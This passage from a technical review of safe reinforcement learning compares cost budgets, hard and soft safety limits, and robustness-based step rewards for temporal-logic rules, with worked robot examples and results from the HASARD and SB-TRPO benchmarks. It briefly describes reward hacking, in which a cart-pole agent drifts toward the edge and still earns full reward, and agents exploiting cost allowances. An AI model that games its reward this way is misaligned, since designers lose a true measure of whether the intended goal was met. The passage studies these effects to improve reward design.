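The robot with two routes uses its whole budget without hovering at the safety limit. Its satisfaction probability is 75%, and none of its trips needs to be a near miss. When each violating trajectory has a cost of 1, a positive budget is a permitted rate of violation, and the best policy uses all of it if the task rewards doing so.

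When the cost counts unsafe steps, the same budget permits many patterns of them. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as a typical budget in Safety Gymnasium. If each unsafe step costs 1, an agent could use up this budget with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or with 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

With a budget of zero, the theorem is trivially true. Safety costs are normally zero or more, so every policy within the budget has a cost of exactly zero and therefore uses all of it. A robot that passes 1 mm from a hazard and one that passes 1 m from it both qualify. As in the one-decision example, a task that pulls towards the hazard still draws the best policy to its edge. The convergence proof of Fan and colleagues doesn't help here either. Zero is the lowest possible cost, so the gradient of a smoothly varying cost vanishes there, but their proof assumes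 this never happens.

### Soft and hard limits in experiments

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark with both soft and hard safety limits. Its six tasks are based on the video game Doom, and the agent has a first-person view. In the default, soft setting, the agent has a positive cost budget. In the hard setting, the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode with heavy costs and no reward or brings a severe penalty within the game. In one task, the agent collects items among pools of lava. Under the soft limit, it loses a little health for each moment it spends on the lava, while under the hard limit, any contact kills it.

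The table gives average results on the easiest level for PPOLag, an algorithm that adjusts the weight on safety costs during training to meet the budget.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Soft: reward | Soft: cost | Hard: reward | Hard: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much weight | 7.51 | 52.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 42.40 | 52.00 | 1.15 | 12.49 |
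| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 36.37 | 5.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | Harming neutral characters | 29.09 | 5.61 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | Damage from falls | 147.24 | 44.96 | 194.4 | 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Harming neutral characters or itself | 21.49 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the soft setting, the agent used up its cost budget. Tomilin and colleagues also retrained PPOLag with higher and lower budgets. Its average cost followed the budget each time, and it earned less reward under tighter budgets. This happened both with graded costs, such as fall damage that increases with height, and with costs that count harmful items.

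These policies used the full budget but weren't the best available. Over ten episodes of Volcanic Venture, a human player averaged a score of 57.12 at a cost of 45.97. PPOPID, which Tomilin and colleagues consider the strongest of their algorithms, scored 45.23 at a cost of 50.53. The human had a wider choice of actions, but the comparison still shows that a skilful policy can score higher while violating less. When the theorem's conditions hold, the best policy uses the full budget, but many poor policies do too.

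Under the hard limit, PPOLag earned almost nothing in five of the six tasks. The training curves show that it mostly learned to do nothing, which is the opposite of hovering. The exception was Precipice Plunge, where the agent learned to climb down a cave with very little fall damage. Comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because the hard setting also changes what happens in the game after a mistake. An agent that loses everything the first time it touches lava has little chance to learn how to collect items beside it.

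Wagner and colleagues trained four existing algorithms on Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 0 and again with a limit of 15, changing nothing else. In Car Circle, a robot car earns reward for driving around a circle but must stay within a boundary. In Point Goal, a simpler robot must reach goals without touching hazards. In Swimmer Velocity, a swimming robot must obey a speed limit. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation.

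| Algorithm | Car Circle, limit 0 | Car Circle, limit 15 | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 0 | Swimmer Velocity, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 44% | 79% | 82% | 33% | 0% |
| CPO | 99% | 54% | 86% | 69% | 99% | 0.1% |
| RCPO | 90% | 61% | 85% | 71% | 67% | 0% |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 69% | 88% | 66% | 97% | 0.9% |

The larger allowance made the agents less safe in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The change was largest in Swimmer Velocity, where agents with a limit of 15 broke the speed limit in almost every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the agents took advantage of the allowance "without substantially improving rewards", but their Car Circle results don't fit this. Safe reward, which counts an episode's reward as zero if the episode includes a violation, rose there from 0.96 to 8.3 for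 CPO and from 0.54 to 11 for C-TRPO, even though many more episodes counted as zero. With a limit of 0, these two algorithms had been so cautious that the car barely learned to circle.

SB-TRPO, the algorithm that Wagner and colleagues propose, is designed to reach zero cost without this paralysis. At each update, it calculates how far one small change to the policy could reduce the cost. It requires only a fixed fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. In Car Circle, 99% of its episodes had no violations, and its safe reward was 7.5. On the harder Point Goal task, only 68% had no violations, and the average cost was 18 per episode. CPO reached 86% on this task, but its safe reward was negative. None of the algorithms eliminated violations on the harder tasks, even with a target of zero cost.

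These experiments measure rewards, costs and the share of safe episodes, but not how close the safe episodes came to a hazard. Wagner and colleagues report that in Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes began crossing the boundary again for a while. They attribute this to the update, which ignores how far a safe policy is from the unsafe region. They also note that in the Goal and Push tasks the cost is 1 only when the robot touches a hazard, so near misses provide little information that could help it stay away.

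### Is it a fault to spend the whole budget?

If the budget sets how much cost is acceptable, an agent that uses all of it is optimising correctly. Wagner and colleagues accept this for costs such as battery use, because a robot gains nothing by returning with charge to spare. They reject it where any violation would be a catastrophe, because no number of catastrophes is an acceptable target.

Researchers disagree about which applications need a hard limit and which need an adjustable budget. Wagner and colleagues say autonomous vehicles must never break speed or distance limits in critical zones. Tomilin and colleagues give autonomous vehicles as an example of a system that needs an adjustable budget, because pedestrians are unpredictable and sensors are limited. They reserve the hard limit for cases like nuclear reactor control. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different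 quantities. A designer can forbid a car from choosing to exceed a speed limit, but can't guarantee that it will never be in a collision.

The argument for using the whole budget also requires that someone chose it by deciding how much harm is acceptable, which rarely happens in benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues set their default budgets by experiment, to make the tasks challenging while allowing some error. Wagner and colleagues report that agents need well below 1 violation per episode to make progress on some tasks and around 17 on others, and object that a positive budget then becomes a setting to tune. An agent that uses all of such a budget is matching a level of violations that someone chose to make training work.

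Even with a carefully chosen budget, a policy can exceed it if the cost is measured inaccurately. Suppose the two-route robot's sensor misses one hazard crossing in five. The measured cost is then 0.8p, so the best policy according to the sensor takes the risky route 31.25% of the time, and its true cost is 25% over budget. A robot that took the risky route only 10% of the time would have stayed within the budget despite the faulty sensor. The algorithm of Fan and colleagues has to estimate its cost from a learned prediction and a batch of recent trajectories, using a formula they describe as a heuristic with no general guarantee of accuracy. Because the algorithm aims for the budget itself, an estimate that is too low by some amount lets the true cost exceed the budget by the same amount.

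A change in conditions after training has a similar effect. If crossing the hazard came to cost 2 instead of 1, a policy that had used the whole budget of 0.25 would now cost 0.5, while the more cautious robot would cost 0.2 and stay within the budget. This part of the case against using the whole budget rests on arithmetic, since none of the experiments in this section changed the conditions after training. The closest evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. In the digit experiment by Lanzillotta and colleagues, the network that stayed closer to its limit in training lost more of its compliance on new images.

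A designer who wants a reserve has to set the budget below the real limit, because the best policy will use the whole budget when the task rewards further violations. With a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.25, the robot with the faulty sensor would have a true cost of exactly 0.25. The same reserve would be too small if the cost of each crossing doubled, because the total would then be 0.4 even with a perfect sensor.

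## What changes when robustness is paid out at every step?

A cost budget suits reinforcement learning because the cost it limits is already a sum over steps. Robustness isn't such a sum, so Li and colleagues gave it as a single reward at the end of the episode. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh object in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* that such a reward gives every state in the episode equal credit or blame. Many researchers therefore convert robustness into step rewards that a learning algorithm can add up. Each conversion changes what the agent gains by staying away from the limit.

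### Adding up the margins

The simplest per-step reward is the agent's current margin. A robot that spends nine steps at a margin of 2 and one step at −1 then earns 17. A robot that spends all ten steps at a margin of 1 keeps the rule but earns only 10. Robustness ranks the second robot higher, at 1 compared with −1 for the first. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call a score "sound" if its sign matches whether the rule was kept. They note that most of the recent alternatives to robustness lacked soundness, which had been dropped to make optimisation easier.

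When robustness is summed over steps, crossing the limit by 1 m for one step lowers the total by as much as giving up 1 m of clearance for one step anywhere else. The wall-scanning robot would still settle at a margin of λ − 1 if it received its task reward and λm at every step, because the same trade-off repeats. Rewarding robustness at every step makes a difference when a short violation brings an unusually large gain. A delivery robot that could save 20 steps by cutting across a forbidden corner would lose very little reward for the step or two it spent inside.

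Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's own method keeps part of the rule's structure. For a rule that begins with "always", they cut the trajectory into short windows and score the condition after "always" from each step to the end of its window. Their cart-pole task uses 15-step windows and requires the pole to stay within 2° of upright, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed to eventually fall below 0.01. The "eventually" still covers later steps in the window, but a sum replaces the outer "always", so good steps can again offset bad ones.

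Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wanted to replace a binary step reward, which gives 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12° and the cart is within 2 units, and −10 otherwise. Under that reward, the cart can drift slowly towards the edge and still earn the maximum, provided the episode ends before it gets there. They call this reward hacking. Tighter limits would reduce the drift, but Balakrishnan and Deshmukh argue that the agent would then find too few rewarded states and take longer to train.

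### The lowest margin so far

Giving robustness once, at the end, prevents good steps from offsetting bad ones, but it makes the right weight depend on the length of the job. Suppose the robot scans for N steps, receiving a task reward of −(m + 1)²/2 at each step for a margin of m metres, and then receives Λ times its robustness. Only the smallest margin affects robustness, so extra clearance at any other step just reduces the task reward. The robot therefore does best by keeping a constant margin of Λ/N − 1. With Λ = 15, it stays 50 cm clear of the limit in a ten-step job, exactly on the limit in a fifteen-step job, and 25 cm inside the forbidden zone in a twenty-step job.

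A designer can avoid this by rewarding the robot at every step for its lowest margin so far. The safety reward then grows with the length of the job, and at a weight of 1.5 per step the robot chooses a margin of 50 cm however long it works. But the robot has no reason to recover from a low margin. If a gust of wind reduces its margin to 10 cm, its lowest margin can never rise above 10 cm again. Moving back out would reduce its task reward without raising its safety reward, so it stays at 10 cm. If the gust pushed it 30 cm past the limit, it would keep working there for the same reason.

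The total reward also depends on when the margin dips. In a ten-step trajectory with a margin of 0.5 everywhere else, a one-step dip to 0.1 lowers the total by 4 if it comes at the first step and by 0.4 if it comes at the last. Robustness itself falls by 0.4 in both cases.

### Waiting outside a goal

Rules with "eventually" can produce a different kind of hovering. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a charging station. It earns 0.9 for each step it spends just outside and 10 for arriving, which ends the episode. With 100 steps left, a robot that keeps track of time does best to wait outside for 99 steps and arrive on the last one. This earns 99.1 but leaves no room for delay. A robot that can't keep track of time does better to wait outside for all 100 steps, which earns 90, than to arrive at once, which earns 10, so it never satisfies the rule.

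Discounting helps only if it is strong. Waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 but 90 when γ is 0.99. Partial credit causes the hovering here because the robot collects it again at every step.

### Exponential step rewards

Aksaray and colleagues derived their step rewards from the log-sum-exp approximation,

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log[exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)],

where β is a positive constant. The largest term dominates the sum, and the result exceeds the true maximum by at most (log n)/β. For ten steps and β = 50, the value in their tests, that is about 0.05. Reversing the signs gives a matching approximation of the minimum. They then dropped the outer logarithm and the factor 1/β, since taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. What remains is a sum of step rewards.

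For an "always" rule, the step reward is −exp(−βr), where r is the robustness of the condition at that step. The binary version replaces r with 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| r | Graded step reward | Binary step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 × 10⁻²² | −2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | −0.0067 | −2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0 | −1 | −2 × 10⁻²² |
| −0.1 | −148 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −7.2 × 10¹⁰ | −1 |

Under the graded version, raising robustness from −0.1 to 0.1 adds 148 to the reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds less than 0.01. If nothing competes with safety, the best policy still keeps the larger margin, but a learning algorithm working from noisy estimates would hardly detect such a small difference.

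If the wall-scanning robot receives this reward along with its task reward, then at a margin of m metres, backing away loses task reward at a rate of m + 1 per metre and gains safety reward at a rate of 50·exp(−50m) per metre. The two rates are equal at a margin of about 0.077, so the robot settles just under 8 cm from the limit. Multiplying the safety reward by ten moves it out only to 12 cm. Changing the constant β has a larger effect, with a margin of 27 cm at β = 5 and 1.2 cm at β = 500. A larger β approximates the minimum more closely but leaves the robot closer to the limit.

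This reward tolerates mistakes in the weights. Doubling the task reward pushed the robot into the forbidden zone under the strong hinge, capped and full robustness rewards. Here, doubling it only reduces the margin from 7.7 cm to 6.3 cm, because the penalty grows steeply near the limit.

Dropping the logarithm can change which option ranks higher when outcomes are random, because the logarithm preserves the order of fixed numbers but not always the order of averages. Suppose a robot can choose a guaranteed margin of 0.05 or a gamble with a 90% chance of a margin of 1 and a 10% chance of −0.1. The gamble has the higher expected robustness, 0.89 against 0.05. But the exponential reward favours the safer option, which averages −0.08 against −14.8 for the gamble.

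With the binary version, the summed reward can favour the less safe policy. The step reward is almost zero when the condition holds and −1 when it doesn't, so the sum in effect counts the violating steps. A trajectory with one violating step earns −1 and a trajectory with ten earns −10, although both break the rule. The sum therefore gives partial credit for breaking the rule less often, but not for breaking it by less. A policy with exactly one violating step in every trajectory averages −1. A policy that keeps the rule in nine trajectories out of ten, but has 20 violating steps in the tenth, averages −2. The sum ranks the first policy higher, even though it never keeps the rule and the second has a satisfaction probability of 90%. Aksaray and colleagues give a bound on how much satisfaction probability their conversion can lose, but their proof assumes that dropping the logarithm makes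 no difference, and the bound fails in this example.

For an "eventually" rule, the graded step reward is exp(βr), which largely removes the incentive to wait outside a goal. A robot 10 cm outside would need about 22,000 steps to earn as much as it would in one step 10 cm inside. The incentive still exists very close to the boundary, where three steps 1 cm outside earn more than one step 1 cm inside.

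### Partial credit that cancels out

Potential-based shaping gives partial credit during training without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state a score Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. The agent gains reward for moving to a better state and loses it by moving back.

Over a trajectory of N steps, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

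γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy. If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's expected return from that starting state then shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. This is the invariance theorem. The requirement that final potentials be zero is its terminal condition. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so a bounded potential is enough.

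The designer could assign a potential of 0.9 to the spot just outside the charging station, instead of a reward of 0.9 per step. With no discounting, the robot would then earn 0.9 for reaching that spot and the arrival reward of 10 minus 0.9 for going in. Waiting would earn it nothing, so it would have no reason to wait.

The same cancellation limits what shaping can do about margins. Suppose the wall-scanning robot has a strong binary penalty, and the designer adds its margin as a potential. Approaching the limit now lowers the reward immediately and backing away restores it, but under the best policy the robot still stands exactly on the limit. This kind of shaping can't change whether the best policy hovers. It can only affect how quickly training finds that policy, and where the agent is if training stops early.

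If the designer forgets the terminal condition, the robot keeps its final potential as extra reward. With no discounting and a weight of 1.5 on the potential, it would work at the limit until the last step and then back away to 50 cm, because only its final position earns that extra reward.

### The behaviour-tree reward

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, combine two potentials, one that cancels and one designed not to. The leaves of a temporal behaviour tree are STL formulas, and its branches combine them in sequence, in parallel, or as alternatives. The paper's step reward has three terms.

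The main term of the reward at each step is α(γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φₜ is the robustness of the trajectory up to step t and α is a weight. The intermediate values cancel as in reward shaping, but the final potential Φ_N isn't set to zero, so the discounted total is αγᴺΦ_N − αΦ₀. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove this identity and use it to bound the satisfaction probability. Without discounting, the total is the final robustness times α, minus a constant. If Φ_N were set to zero, the total would be −αΦ₀ regardless of how well the agent did the task.

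For an "always" rule, Φₜ is the lowest margin so far. The agent loses reward each time it sets a new low, but without discounting it loses nothing more by staying there. Discounting also weakens the incentive to keep a margin in long trajectories. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the final robustness has 37% of its undiscounted weight.

After a violation, the lowest margin can no longer recover, so the main term gives the agent no incentive to return. A hinge penalty applied at every step provides one. If a task reward pulled the wall-scanning robot inwards and a gust pushed it 30 cm past the limit, a hinge weight of at least 1 would bring it back only as far as the limit, because the main term can't reward further recovery.

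The last term deals with masking, in which the weakest part of a combined rule hides changes in the others. Suppose a robot must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. It is 3 m short of the goal and 40 cm clear of the obstacle, so its robustness is −3. Passing 5 cm from the obstacle doesn't change that number. The close pass matters only once the robot reaches the goal, when it limits the robustness to 0.05. If the goal region has a radius of 20 cm, clearance above 20 cm never raises the robustness, because the goal margin is at most 20 cm.

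To expose the hidden changes, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add the robustness values of all the parallel subtasks and use the sum as a second potential. This one does end at zero. Passing close to the obstacle now lowers the reward immediately, which can guide learning, but the shaping rewards still add up to a constant over the trajectory, so they add no incentive for the best policy to keep clear.

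A designer could also replace the minimum with a score that responds to every part of the rule. Varnai and Dimarogonas propose a weighted average in which the values nearest the lowest count most. It preserves soundness, and a parameter, set to 3 in their tests, controls how closely it follows the minimum. Suppose a robot's margin dips to 0.1 m at one of ten steps. The score is 0.1 if the robot stays at 0.1 m for the other nine steps, 0.137 if it spends them at 0.17 m, and 0.1 again if it spends them at 0.5 m. The robot therefore gains by backing away slightly after the dip, but loses that gain if it backs away much further. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any score with all the properties they want must sometimes fall when one part of the rule improves.

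An older score they examine, based on arithmetic and geometric means, gives 0.45 when the other nine steps are at 0.5, so it does reward a full recovery. But if the dip went just past the limit, the score would drop from about 0.44 to below zero. It therefore rewards extra clearance on the safe side and still has the sharp loss of a binary reward at the limit.

The table applies several of these step rewards to the three five-step trajectories beside the wall, in which the robot stays 45 cm clear of the limit, grazes it, or crosses it by 5 cm. The weights are 1, β is 50 in the exponential rewards, and there is no discounting. The behaviour-tree totals leave out the masking term, which would shift all three totals equally.

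| Step reward | Keeps well clear | Grazes the limit | Breaks it by 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current margin | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Lowest margin so far | 2.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Graded exponential | 0.00 | −1.00 | −12.18 |
| Binary exponential | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Behaviour tree | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.70 |

The current margin, the lowest margin and the behaviour-tree reward all give the robot more for its 45 cm of clearance than for avoiding the 5 cm violation. The graded exponential gives it about eleven times as much for avoiding the violation as for the clearance. In the behaviour-tree reward, the hinge doubles the penalty for the last 5 cm from 0.05 to 0.10.

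### Memory, reward machines and tubes

Some of these rewards also require the agent to remember part of its history. For a single "always" rule, the agent needs only one extra number, the lowest margin so far, but more complicated rules need more. In one test by Aksaray and colleagues, the agent had to visit each of two regions within every two-step interval. Storing its last three positions turned 16 grid cells into 676 possible histories. At the same rate of growth, there would be more than 300 million ten-step histories.

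Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, store only the progress that matters to the rule. They use a reward machine, a small automaton whose current location records that progress and determines the reward, and add clocks to it. For example, if a robot must return to a region within one second of leaving it, each departure starts a clock. If time runs out before the robot returns, that part of the memory moves permanently to a rejecting location. The memory can still grow when many deadlines overlap, so in their tests they limit it to 50 entries and treat any overflow as a failure.

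The graded part of the reward comes from hypothetical measurement noise. The machine uses the margin to compute the probability that a condition holds, rather than a yes-or-no result, and assigns probabilities to several locations accordingly. The reward at each step is proportional to the total probability in accepting locations. In a worked example, the probability that the condition holds is 0.5 at the limit and rises linearly to 1 at a margin of 0.5.

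Applied to a plain "always" rule, this penalizes lingering near the limit. At a margin of 0.1, the machine moves 40% of the remaining probability to the rejecting location at each step, so after five steps only 8% is left to earn rewards. Under the lowest-margin reward, staying at that margin for extra steps would not have reduced the reward further. At margins of 0.5 or above, the machine moves no probability, so extra clearance earns nothing.

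For their tests, Bozkurt and colleagues shifted this band to the safe side. A signal must stay between −6 and 6, rise above 3, and later fall below −3. The chance of rejection is zero until the signal is within one unit of the safety limit, and reaches 1 at the limit. A visit to the upper target earns full credit only if the signal reaches 4. The signal can therefore peak between 4 and 5 without losing reward, although robustness would be highest at 4.5. For the safety limit, this works much like robustness capped at one unit.

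They also define a discrete version without the imagined noise. For a safety rule, it gives the full step reward until the first violation and nothing afterwards. The reward is the same at every safe margin, but an agent gets partial credit for lasting longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that keeps the rule for 100 steps and then breaks it earns 63% of the maximum for an endless task.

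Jagabathula and colleagues avoid storing history by planning more before training. They convert the formula into a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, chosen so that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. The agent then needs only its current state and the time. For a round tube, the reward at each step is k(R − distance from the centre), where R is the tube's current radius and k is a weight. The reward is zero at the tube's boundary and negative outside it.

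Near the tube's wall, this reward behaves like full robustness added up over steps, so, as with any sum of margins, an agent can make up for a step outside the tube by staying near the centre on other steps. For box-shaped tubes, the reward also adds the margins in each dimension, so one quantity can compensate for another within a single step. In the paper's cart-pole task, the cart must at one stage be between 4 and 5 while the pole stays within 15°, or 0.26 radians, of upright. If the tube matched these limits and both weights were 1, a perfectly upright pole would earn 0.26 and a cart 0.2 outside its range would lose only 0.2, leaving a positive reward of 0.06 for a step that violates the cart's limit.

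How close the agent comes to the safety limit also depends on where the designer puts the tube. If the tube's wall runs 30 cm inside the limit, the agent has a reason to turn back before it reaches that wall, and it can stray slightly outside the tube without crossing the limit. In one test by Jagabathula and colleagues, the cart briefly left its tube. They count it as an advantage that the reward still draws the agent back towards the centre, but acknowledge that even a brief excursion could cause a collision where safety is critical.

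## When does a higher average robustness mean more violations?

Most of the examples so far are deterministic, so each policy has a single margin. With wind or wheel slip, the same policy has a different margin on every run. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) treats both whether a trajectory satisfies the rule and its numerical robustness as random quantities. A designer can maximize either the probability of satisfying the rule or the expected robustness. The probability depends only on how often the margin falls below zero, while expected robustness also depends on how large the margins are.

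### Two reversals

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes past a restricted area. On a narrow path, it always clears the limit by 1 m. On an open field, it clears the limit by 10 m on 90% of trips and slides 1 m over it on the other 10%. The field has an expected robustness of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, against 1 for the path. A robot that maximises expected robustness therefore takes the field and crosses the limit on 10% of its trips, although it would never cross it on the path.

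A different reversal can occur when no policy is reliable. Suppose one policy always violates the limit by 1 cm, and another satisfies it with 1 m to spare half the time and violates it by 5 m the other half. Their expected robustness values are −0.01 and −2, so the robot chooses the policy that always violates the limit over the one that violates it half the time. This choice is sensible if the harm grows with the depth of the violation, but a mistake if all violations are equally bad.

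Choosing the field is harder to defend, because nine metres of spare clearance on one trip don't help anyone harmed on another. The best argument for it is that the designer's model may be wrong. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, argue that systems often fail because they lack robustness to modelling errors, disturbances and changed conditions. If an unmodelled drift carried every trajectory 1.5 m closer to the restricted area, the robot on the path would break the rule every time, while the robot on the field would still keep it nine times in ten.

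Both reversals follow from an equation that Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, use to split expected robustness into its parts:

E[R] = P · E[R | R > 0] + (1 − P) · E[R | R < 0].

Here R is the robustness and P is the satisfaction probability. The other two terms are the average robustness of the successes and of the failures. The equation requires that R has no chance of being exactly zero. A policy can raise the average robustness E[R] by succeeding more often, by succeeding by a wider margin, or by failing by a narrower margin, but only the first reduces the number of violations.

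The main example from Bartocci and colleagues is a simulated chemical network that settles at either a low or a high number of molecules. The rule requires the count to reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay at or above 300 for 15. About 46% of runs satisfied the rule. Robustness averaged 170 in the successful runs, −240 in the failed runs, and −53 overall. They point out that a network that settles just above 300 and often dips below it could have the same satisfaction probability. The robustness distribution distinguishes this hovering from a network with two well-separated outcomes.

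In practice, higher expected robustness often goes with a higher satisfaction probability. The correlation between them was 0.97 when Bartocci and colleagues varied one reaction rate in the network, and 0.84 when they varied the threshold of 300 instead. They also searched for the reaction rate with the highest expected robustness, with a penalty whenever the satisfaction probability fell below 0.75. In ten repeats, the search settled near the top of the allowed range, where the average satisfaction probability was 1, so the penalty didn't affect the final choice. These results come from one small model, and a high correlation across many settings doesn't guarantee that the same setting is best for both measures. Requiring a satisfaction probability of at least 0.75 would also have allowed the robot to take the field.

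### Noise beside the wall

Noise changes the earlier comparison between penalties for the wall-scanning robot. Suppose the robot aims for a margin of m metres, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m shifts its position. The noise lowers the expected task reward by the same small amount at every distance, so the robot still loses task reward at a rate of m + 1 per metre as it backs away.

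With full robustness and a weight λ of 1.1, the robot aims for λ − 1 = 0.1, exactly as it would without noise. A shift of 10 cm outwards adds as much reward as a shift of 10 cm inwards removes, so the noise cancels out of the average. The limit is now one standard deviation away, so the robot crosses it about 16% of the time.

A binary penalty B doesn't cancel in this way, because a shift outwards earns nothing, while a shift across the limit costs the full penalty. The expected penalty is B times the chance of crossing, and backing away reduces that chance. The best aim satisfies

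(B/σ) · φ(m/σ) = m + 1,

where φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. For B = 2, this gives a margin of about 0.195, and the robot crosses the limit about 2.6% of the time. Without noise, it would have stood exactly on the limit.

The table also covers the hinge penalty and other noise levels. Each entry gives the margin the robot aims for and how often it crosses the limit.

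| Standard deviation of noise | Full robustness, λ = 1.1 | Hinge, λ = 1.5 | Binary, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cm, 0% | 0 cm, 0% | 0 cm, 0% |
| 5 cm | 10 cm, 2.3% | −2 cm, 65% | 11.5 cm, 1.1% |
| 10 cm | 10 cm, 16% | −4 cm, 64% | 19.5 cm, 2.6% |
| 20 cm | 10 cm, 31% | −6 cm, 62% | 30 cm, 6.7% |

The hinge does worst, although its weight was enough to hold the robot at the limit when there was no noise. With noise, a robot aiming at the limit is on the safe side half the time, where the hinge is flat, so on average backing away gains only half the hinge's weight. With a weight of 2, the robot would aim exactly at the limit and cross it half the time. The weight would have to be about 47 to match the binary penalty's 2.6%.

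The weights in the table are arbitrary, and full robustness with a weight of 1.195 would also make the robot aim for 19.5 cm. But the designer would have to know the amount of noise to choose that weight, whereas under the binary penalty the robot adjusts its own margin. The drawback is that the binary penalty must be larger when there is noise. The smallest B that keeps the robot from driving up to the wall rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, because staying near the limit now involves occasional penalties and some lost task reward.

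The difference also affects how much reward the robot would give up to move more precisely. Suppose it could halve the 10 cm noise by driving slowly. Under the binary penalty, this would be worth about 0.13 in reward. Under full robustness, it would be worth only 0.004, all of it from the task reward.

Over many steps, robustness is the smallest margin at any step, and its expected value falls as the noise grows. In a ten-step job with fresh noise at each step, the expected minimum is about 15 cm below the margin the robot aims for. But this gap is the same at every distance, so it gives the robot no reason to back away. If the robot receives a reward of 11 times its robustness at the end of the job, it still aims for a margin of 10 cm and breaks the rule in about 82% of jobs.

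### A proof that the two aims agree

Jones and colleagues argue that, for a certain class of systems, maximising expected robustness also maximises the probability of satisfying the rule. Their Proposition 1 covers rules of the form "eventually ψ", where ψ is a condition on a short stretch of the trajectory. They leave out "always" rules for lack of space, so the proposition doesn't apply to rules such as "always keep clear of something".

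In their model, the agent moves between the cells of a grid, and its state is the sequence of cells it has just visited. The proposition has three assumptions:

- Each state determines the verdict on ψ, so either every trajectory through those cells satisfies ψ or none does.
- Robustness has a finite minimum and maximum.
- States closer to satisfying ψ, or deeper inside the set that satisfies it, are at least as likely to exceed any given robustness value.

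In the proof, Jones and colleagues write expected robustness in terms of the satisfaction probability p. One part, weighted by p, depends on how deeply the agent satisfies the condition when it succeeds, and the other, weighted by 1 − p, depends on how far it falls short when it fails. They find that the derivative with respect to p is positive and conclude that any policy with higher expected robustness also has a higher satisfaction probability.

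The derivative holds both depths fixed, but a change of policy can alter them. Suppose a robot in a corridor of equal cells must eventually enter a goal, and has time to reach only one of two. It can reach the middle of a wide goal, 1 m from the edge, with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise gets stuck 20 cm outside it. It can always reach the middle of a narrow goal, 10 cm from the edge. The wide goal has an expected robustness of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, compared with 0.1 for the narrow one. All three assumptions hold, but a robot that maximises expected robustness chooses the wide goal and fails a tenth of the time, when it could always succeed. It would make the same choice if the middle of the wide goal were only 14 cm from the edge.

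The conclusion does hold if every policy has the same average depth of success and the same average depth of failure, because expected robustness then depends only on p and rises with it. Jones and colleagues also give a more practical reason why the two aims can coincide. In one of their tests, the robot must stay in or out of certain regions for several steps, and a robot deep inside a region is less likely to leave it by accident. A larger margin therefore makes success more likely in that test, whereas in the corridor the robot can get a larger margin only by taking a risk.

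### A lower bound on satisfaction

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a weaker result that allows for chance. For their behaviour-tree reward, let U be the final robustness, weighted and discounted, minus the accumulated penalties for unsafe steps. Maximising the expected return is the same as maximising the expected value of U. If U* is the highest value that any possible trajectory can reach, and it is positive and finite, then

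satisfaction probability ≥ E[U] / U*.

A trajectory that breaks the rule has a robustness of at most zero, and one that keeps it has a robustness of at most U*. The average robustness therefore can't exceed U* times the share of trajectories that keep the rule.

The bound can be far below the true probability of satisfaction. In the example of the robot with the path and the field, let U be the robustness without discounting or extra penalties. The best possible trajectory has a margin of 10, so the bound is 8.9/10 = 0.89 for the field and 1/10 = 0.1 for the path. The true probabilities are 0.9 for the field and 1 for the path. A designer who compared the bounds would choose the field, which has more violations. The bound guarantees a satisfaction probability of 95% only if the average U is at least 95% of its best possible value, which a reliable policy with modest margins can't reach.

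Krsmanović and Finkbeiner obtain a much stronger result when each action has only one possible outcome. Suppose that the agent has finitely many actions and steps, and that almost every starting state allows a trajectory with a positive U. Then every policy that maximises the expected return keeps the rule with probability 1. From each starting state, a sequence of actions produces only one trajectory, so the best policy follows the trajectory with the highest U, and a positive U means that the trajectory keeps the rule.

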